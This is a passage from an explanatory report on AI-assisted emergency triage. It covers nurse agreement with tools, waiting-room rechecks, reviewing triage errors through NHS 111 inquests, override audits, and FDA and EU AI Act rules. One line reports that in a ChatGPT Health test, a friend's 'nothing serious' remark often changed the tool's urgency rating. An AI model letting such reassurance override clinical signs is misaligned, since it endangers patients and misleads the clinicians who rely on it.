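| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
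| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses with the tool rated a smaller share of patients urgent (levels 1 and 2), yet they identified more of those who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. If that result holds, they had become better at distinguishing high-risk patients from others, because lowering the threshold for an urgent rating would have increased the share rated urgent. Patients also reached their first care area sooner, with the largest improvements among the critically ill, who reached critical care more than two hours earlier.

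The mix of patients may also have changed. Even if all 7,840 additional visits in the period with the tool had been for minor problems, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen only to about 30% without a change in how nurses rated people. It rose to 35%, so extra minor visits alone can't explain the shift. But the consecutive half-years being compared covered different seasons, and the first "before" period probably included the pandemic winter of 2020 to 2021. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

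Taylor and colleagues didn't establish whether patients were better off. A hospital can easily see the benefits of faster care, since revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, but it would have to search for any patient whom a nurse had wrongly moved down to level 4. Chest pain became more common among patients with low ratings, which is reassuring if the tool was picking out the harmless cases but worrying otherwise.

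### Agreement with the tool and the effect of its reasons

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who agreed often generally did better than the tool alone, and those who rarely agreed did worse. The researchers warn that the first group may simply have been better at triage, so a hospital that encouraged its nurses to agree more might not improve their decisions.

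More accurate nurses would agree with a good tool more often even if they never looked at it. In a hypothetical example, a tool correctly sorts 80% of patients into urgent and non-urgent. Two nurses work without seeing its output. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The first nurse will agree with the tool in 74% of cases and the second in 56%. Only the first nurse is usually right when the two disagree with the tool.

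In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by epocrates, triage nurses correctly predicted whether patients would need admission 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a machine learning model. Combining the two was no better than using the model alone. However, predicting an admission is a different task from spotting a patient in danger, where a nurse's view of how ill someone looks may help more.

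None of this shows whether the tool's explanations helped. Nurses began seeing the suggested level and the reason for it at the same time, and they also had to say whether they agreed, which may have made them think harder, so the results might have been the same without the reason. A hospital could test this by randomly hiding the reason for some patients while still showing the level, as the Vienna researchers did with their survival estimates.

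### How many extra alarms a department can absorb

Other departments may have to accept more false alarms to miss fewer sick patients. Ashour and El-Banna's review found that AI models rank patients well, with a model giving a critically ill patient a higher risk than another patient about 87% of the time across four pooled studies. The reviewers stress that good ranking doesn't establish better decisions at the cutoff a hospital uses, and few of the studies reported results at such cutoffs.

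Their modelled projection is 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. A department that sees 250 patients a day reaches 10,000 visits in 40 days, so it would miss one fewer critical illness every one to three days and handle one to three extra false alarms each day.

On a quiet day, the charge nurse could probably find room for three more urgent patients. When every bed is full, each of them goes ahead of someone else in the waiting room, whom the triage nurse may have under-triaged.

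### Waiting and reassessment

A patient given the wrong level now depends on someone noticing the error. If the nurse assigned level 3 to the woman with asthma, the woman may wait longer than she would have at level 4. Levin and colleagues explain that departments often send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area, while level 3 patients join the ordinary queue.

The most reliable signal is a second set of vital signs. A breathing rate that has risen from 26 to 32 shows that the patient is getting worse. A drop to 14 could mean either that she has recovered or that she is exhausted and getting worse, so the nurse needs to look at her as well as the number.

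Crowding makes rechecks of waiting patients less frequent just as more people need them. The average number of people waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average wait. If 12 patients an hour join the queue and a recheck takes four minutes, rechecking everyone once takes 48 minutes of staff time when the average wait is one hour, and 96 minutes when it is two hours.

| | Average wait of 1 hour | Average wait of 3 hours |
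|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting | 12 | 36 |
| Nurse time needed to check everyone hourly | 48 minutes per hour | 144 minutes per hour |
| How often one nurse can check each patient | Every hour | Every 2.4 hours |
| Average time before she notices a deterioration | 30 minutes | 72 minutes |

The same number of patients arrive each hour in both columns. On the busier night, the nurse works without a break, yet a patient who starts to deteriorate goes unnoticed for more than twice as long. TechTarget cites a study in which peak overcrowding raised the risk of death by more than 5%, though slow rechecks would be only one of many possible reasons.

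Software could recalculate the woman's risk and alert the nurse if it has risen, but unless she is wearing a monitor, it has no new data until someone measures her again. An alert based on typed observations therefore fails when rechecks are missed. The reason on the screen also goes out of date. A physician could easily read "Oxygen 93%, speaking in short phrases" as her present condition when it may describe her as she was two hours ago. Showing the time of each measurement would help, as would showing the trend, which the Australian intensive care staff asked for.

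A neighbour who came in with the patient may be the first to notice a change. He may tell the nurse that she has stopped talking, which the vital signs on the screen don't show. But in a crowded waiting room, he may have to queue behind people asking how much longer they will wait, and a tired nurse may take his worry for another complaint. He may also have gone home by then. Companions can also be wrongly reassuring. In the ChatGPT Health test, a friend's remark that it was "nothing serious" made the tool change its recommended level more often.

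A nurse who rechecks a patient can move her up to level 2 if she has got worse. Read strictly, the Emergency Nurses Association's rule doesn't cover a patient who is no worse but should have been level 2 from the start. The nurse can still ask the charge nurse or a physician to see the patient immediately, which will protect her more than correcting her triage level would.

### The physician's first contact

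The physician is usually the first person with the time and authority to reassess the patient from the beginning. But the physician has already seen the triage level, and perhaps the reason shown beside it, and will expect a moderately ill patient. A wrongly rated patient may see a clinician sooner in the fast-track area than at level 3, but that clinician will be even less prepared to find serious illness, because nearly everyone there has a minor problem.

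Asking the woman for her account before reading the tool's rationale is a quick safeguard, for the same reason that a telephone nurse shouldn't work only from the handler's record. The inhaler may come up within a minute, and the physician will then easily notice if the rationale leaves it out. A physician who reads the rationale first may ask only about what it contains.

### What emergency staff say they need

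The number of surveys overstates how much evidence there is about what emergency staff want from these tools. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* reports a survey of 151 people recruited through professional networks, starting in Romania. Only 24 worked or studied in emergency medicine. Most of the other medical respondents were students, and the non-medical respondents were mainly engineers and programmers.

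Eight of the 82 medical respondents thought AI had no role in emergency triage. The largest group of respondents had balanced views, and the clinicians and medical students in it worried almost only about who would be liable for an error. Enthusiasts with technical backgrounds worried more than those with medical backgrounds about whether anyone could understand the tool's decisions. The medical enthusiasts cared more about privacy, data quality, fit with the existing workflow, and continuous evaluation. Respondents of all kinds supported real-time monitoring, which could help staff notice when patients in the waiting room deteriorate.

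Nurses elsewhere have asked for more openness. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* describes a pilot at a Jordanian hospital where nurses worried that they couldn't see how the algorithm worked and that they might follow it too readily, particularly when culture affected how a patient described an illness. Research from Lebanon found that triage systems had to be extensively adapted to local diseases and languages before they were accurate enough. Taylor and colleagues also think such tools may work best when developers fit them to each site.

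Nurses' opinions can change once they have used a tool. According to TechTarget, UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts had to overcome its nurses' scepticism about a triage tool called KATE. After a pilot in two emergency departments, it decided to extend the tool to all of them. Nurses who come to like a tool may still hesitate to challenge it, since the Shanghai survey found almost no link between understanding a tool's reasons and feeling safe to question it.

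## Reviewing a triage error afterwards

When nobody catches a triage error during the call or the visit, staff usually learn of it from a death, a complaint or an unexpected admission to intensive care. By then the nurse may not remember the patient, and the software may have changed. Reviewers have to work out what the nurse knew when she made the decision, including the explanation the software showed her.

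### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose a language model suggested level 3 for the woman with asthma, and the triage nurse accepted it. The woman got worse in the waiting room and needed a breathing tube two hours after triage. Suppose the reviewers then find the following.

| What the reviewers need | What they find |
|---|---|
| What the patient said | "I've had eight puffs and it's not touching it" (from the nurse's memory) |
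| What the nurse entered | "Asthma flare. Reliever x8 today." Pulse 112, breathing rate 26, oxygen 93% |
| Software version | 4.2, which the hospital replaced nine days later |
| Recommendation on the screen | Level 3 |
| Explanation on the screen | Not saved |
| Who saw them | Triage nurse at 2:40, physician at 4:35 |
| Action and reason | Nurse accepted level 3; the software asks for a reason only after an override |
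| Outcome | Breathing tube at 4:40, then intensive care |

Some information was lost before the model ran. The patient said the inhaler wasn't working, but the nurse typed only how often she had used it. The wording of the questions matters too. Pulse Today, a news site for general practitioners, reports on the inquest into the 2018 death of a 17-year-old who had been assessed four times by NHS 111. The coroner thought he might not have understood some of the medical terms in the questions. A reviewer can't tell from a recorded "no" whether the patient understood the question.

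The missing explanation is a bigger problem, because the reviewers' conclusion depends on what it was.

| If the screen had shown | What the reviewers might conclude | What the hospital might change |
|---|---|---|
| "Known asthma, mild flare-up, stable." | The rationale left out the inhaler, and the nurse followed the tool although she knew about it | Train nurses to look for what a rationale omits |
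| "Eight doses of reliever today, but oxygen is acceptable, so she can wait." | The rationale gave a warning sign and dismissed it, and the nurse either missed this or found it convincing | Send mismatched cases to a second nurse |
| Level 3 with no reason, because the text failed to load | The nurse had only a number to go on | Fix the fault and tell staff what to do when it happens |

The reviewers can ask the nurse which it was, but she has seen many other screens since, and she now knows how the case ended.

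### Why running the tool again is not enough

The hospital could run the same notes through the tool again. Suppose it does this three weeks later and gets level 2, with the rationale "Eight doses in one day suggests a severe attack." A manager might conclude that the nurse ignored a clear warning, when she may never have seen one.

The new software version could have caused the difference. So could the patient's record, if it now includes a note from intensive care and the tool reads the whole record. The difference could also be chance, since the models that Bolla and colleagues tested sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

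A feature attribution is easier to recover. If the hospital has kept the model, the inputs, the settings and the reference patients, SHAP should give the same shares again, or nearly the same if the software takes random samples. Reviewers can also replay a rule-based protocol exactly if they use the release that was live at the time. A new release of NHS Pathways typically comes out every 12 weeks (NHS England, 2026).

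Running the tool again can show whether it repeats the error. If version 4.2 wrongly suggests level 3 in 45 of 50 runs, the hospital has a repeatable fault to fix. But only a saved copy of the tool's text, with the time it appeared, can show what the nurse read.

### Two deaths after NHS 111 assessments

In England, a coroner who investigates a death and finds a risk of further deaths must send a report to whoever could reduce that risk. Two recent reports show how much depends on people passing on information.

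*Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Lee, 2026) describes the death of Muluembet Yohanes, aged 53. Surgeons removed a large tumour from her pituitary gland on 24 January 2025, and she went home three days later with written advice to seek medical help immediately if she vomited more than once.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 16:00 | Her son told NHS 111 that she had had brain surgery and had been vomiting for 48 hours. The call handler recorded the surgery as a "head injury". The software recommended that she speak to a clinician within two hours. |
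| 31 January, 16:57 | A clinician called her back, heard about the surgery and the vomiting, and advised her to stay at home, drink plenty and eat small amounts. |
| 1 February, 09:37 | Her son called again to say she was worse. He wasn't with her, so the service did no assessment. It advised that she could go to hospital or call NHS 111 herself. |
| 1 February, 11:21 | Someone found her unresponsive. Paramedics arrived at 11:40 and found her in cardiac arrest. |

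Her sodium had fallen to a critically low level, a known complication of this surgery, and she died on 25 February. Lee could not say whether earlier treatment would have saved her.

The most obvious mistake in the record is "head injury", but Lee found that this error raised the call's priority. A reviewer who stopped at the first wrong entry would have blamed a mistake that probably got the caller a faster call-back. The more important omission was that neither the handler nor the clinician asked whether the hospital had given her any advice about warning signs.

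Even a formal inquest can leave gaps in the account of what happened. Lee's report describes the clinician as a pharmacist in one place and an advanced nurse practitioner in another. The reported duration of the vomiting also changed between calls, from 48 hours to "since the previous day".

Lee was concerned that NHS Pathways had no category for neurosurgery and no question about discharge advice. NHS England declined to add neurosurgery to the notes that help handlers choose a pathway, because the system is based on symptoms and can't include a question for every procedure. This objection is reasonable, since NHS Pathways supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month, and adding a five-second question to each would take nearly 3,500 hours a month.

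But a single question about discharge advice would cover many operations. NHS England replied that handlers already have a route for patients with such advice, and that it would review the training for this route. It also pointed out that the vomiting questions include one about any operation in the last seven days, though some calls end before handlers reach it. Yohanes had her surgery exactly seven days before the first call, so by the next morning the correct answer would have been no.

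In the other case, the software's reason for its advice was apparently right, but nobody saw it. *Chloe Ellis* (Longstaff, 2025) reports that Ellis used the NHS 111 online assessment on 31 August 2024 and entered chest and back pain, breathlessness and her use of a contraceptive pill. The algorithm identified a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and advised her to go to an emergency department, but it didn't show her the suspected diagnosis.

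Staff at the emergency department in Dewsbury could not see the assessment and didn't ask what medication she took. They diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home, and she died three days later. Longstaff concluded that she would probably have survived if staff had asked about the pill. NHS 111 could have made the assessment visible to them, but the local health board had not commissioned this.

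The recommendation to go to hospital was correct, so this case would have counted as a success in a check of the algorithm's accuracy. One line about the suspected clot, shown to either the patient or the staff, might have prompted the missing question.

The software in both cases appears to have been rule-based. NHS England says that NHS Pathways underpins all NHS 111 services and supports online triage. The findings therefore don't show how a learned model fails, but a hospital that uses one has the same handovers and could lose the same information.

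Reviewers also need to know which system produced a recommendation. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau*, a coroner in Devon describes how the same information led to a category 1 ambulance response, the most urgent, under the system used for 999 calls, but a category 2 response under NHS Pathways.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once you know an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Reviewers of triage errors are especially exposed to it because they usually open a case after something has gone wrong.

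A saved explanation can make the bias worse. In the earlier invented example, 125 rationales for waiting mentioned a warning sign, and the advice was wrong in 30 of those cases. A reviewer who reads one of the 30 after a death sees a warning that the nurse appears to have ignored. But the nurse had seen similar warnings for 95 patients who could safely wait.

A hospital can reduce this bias by giving reviewers the file without the outcome, mixed with similar files of patients who recovered. If most reviewers would also have chosen level 3, the nurse's decision was ordinary, and telling her to be more careful is unlikely to prevent the next error. The reviewers may still guess that something went wrong, since somebody chose the file for review.

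Documents from before the outcome also help reviewers avoid relying on hindsight. On the day Yohanes went home, her hospital had already identified repeated vomiting as a warning sign, so Lee's concern about her vomiting doesn't rest only on knowing how she died.

Investigators often choose cases by their outcome. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* (2022) summarises a national investigation built around four patients who died of Covid-19 after NHS 111 advised them to stay at home. Investigators can learn from such cases how the advice failed, but not how many callers with the same symptoms stayed at home and recovered. The investigation also looked beyond individual calls. According to *Response of NHS 111 to the Covid-19 pandemic*, published by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, NHS 111 answered only about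 half of its calls in March 2020, so a review of recorded calls would have missed everyone who never got through.

### What override rates can show

A hospital can audit overrides without waiting for a patient to die. The override rate alone is hard to interpret, because nurses may rarely override a tool either because it is good or because they have stopped checking it. Frequent overrides may mean that the tool is bad or just that nurses don't trust it.

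Comparing overrides with outcomes is more informative. In an invented example, two departments each use the same tool for 1,000 patients, and the nurses in each department override it 80 times.

| Tool's recommendation and nurse's decision | Patients in each department | Later critically ill, department A | Later critically ill, department B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can wait", nurse agreed | 760 | 8 | 13 |
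| "Can wait", nurse chose urgent | 40 | 6 | 1 |
| "Urgent", nurse agreed | 160 | 24 | 20 |
| "Urgent", nurse chose to wait | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |

Both departments had an override rate of 8%. In department A, 15% of the patients whom nurses moved up became critically ill, compared with about 1% of those whom both the nurse and the tool rated as able to wait. These nurses noticed something the tool missed. In department B, the overrides were hardly better than random, and nurses left 19 critically ill patients waiting, compared with 10 in department A.

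The nurse and the tool both rated eight of department A's 10 missed patients as able to wait. Reviewers who read only the overrides would find the other two and might conclude that overriding the tool was the main danger. The hospital should therefore also review a sample of cases in which the nurse's rating matched the tool's.

Outcomes can also mislead. If a nurse moves a patient up and early treatment prevents a crisis, the audit will count the override as unnecessary. The audit also omits patients who leave before a physician sees them, die at home or go to another hospital. Ellis was discharged from Dewsbury and died in Leeds, so Dewsbury's records might have shown only a patient with a viral illness who went home. Linking records between hospitals would identify some of these patients.

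Information can also go missing between a telephone service and a patient's own doctor. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mark Simpson Prevention of future deaths report* (2026), a coroner found that NHS 111 had reported a patient's chest pain, which had lasted about seven hours, but the general practice had not added the report to his record. A doctor who checked the record later would not have known about the call.

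### The American test

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, the last of which requires it to let health care professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, reissued its guidance on these criteria on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law.

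For this kind of review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language:

- the intended users and patients;
- the inputs that the software needs;
- how its developers built and tested it, and on what data;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

This is much more than a list of three risk factors. In the invented case, the nurse might have learned from the last item that the tool had no information about whether the inhaler was working.

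Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanation, because the FDA thinks the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, give examples close to triage. A tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can avoid active regulation if only one pathway is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. A tool that does the same for acute back pain after an injury remains a regulated device. Software that detects possible sepsis and alerts staff also remains a regulated device.

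The FDA would probably regulate most emergency triage tools. Hospitals can still use them, but developers can't avoid FDA oversight by adding an explanation. The boundary is unclear, though. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A call about a rash that could wait a few days might not qualify.

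The exemption is also limited to recommendations for health care professionals. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device, and software for call handlers without clinical training presumably does too.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. The Act doesn't apply to NHS 111, because England is outside the EU.

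The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a tool that checks an emergency call for signs of a life-threatening problem and helps the call-taker classify it. This tool is high-risk even though a person makes the decision. In another example, a tool that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not high-risk. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest software would probably be high-risk under this reading.

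Emergency department tools are harder to classify. The Commission's example is a system that prioritises patients "without performing clinical assessment". A risk score that estimates a patient's chance of needing critical care arguably does perform a clinical assessment, so it may be a medical device. A different part of the Act covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a tool falls under both parts, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires its provider to follow the medical device procedure for showing that the tool complies.

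That regulation, adopted in July 2026, also postponed the main duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

When the duties apply, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. The Act's original 2024 text sets these requirements and also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For the listed uses, it gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

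A hospital that hasn't saved the original could have trouble giving such an explanation a year later. The Act's article on logs doesn't specifically require a system to keep the explanation as the nurse saw it, so a hospital that wants this record should ask for it when buying the tool.

### Whether clinicians have time to review the reason

The FDA assumes that time pressure prevents a proper review and increases automation bias. Its guidance cites one conference paper from 2004 for the second claim. Both claims are plausible. The specialists timed in Pavia spent long enough on each explanation to fill a noticeable part of a triage assessment. Potential under-triage was also more common in short NHS 111 calls, though the lack of time may not have caused it.

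Having enough time may not be sufficient for clinicians to review a recommendation well. The Pavia specialists accepted most of the wrong predictions, even though they were not treating patients and knew that some predictions would be wrong. The EU expects the people who oversee these systems to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

The CORA physicians came closest to the review the FDA describes because they had to rate every citation, but they still often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. If a triage nurse did the same, reviewers would find a record showing that she had read the source and agreed with it.
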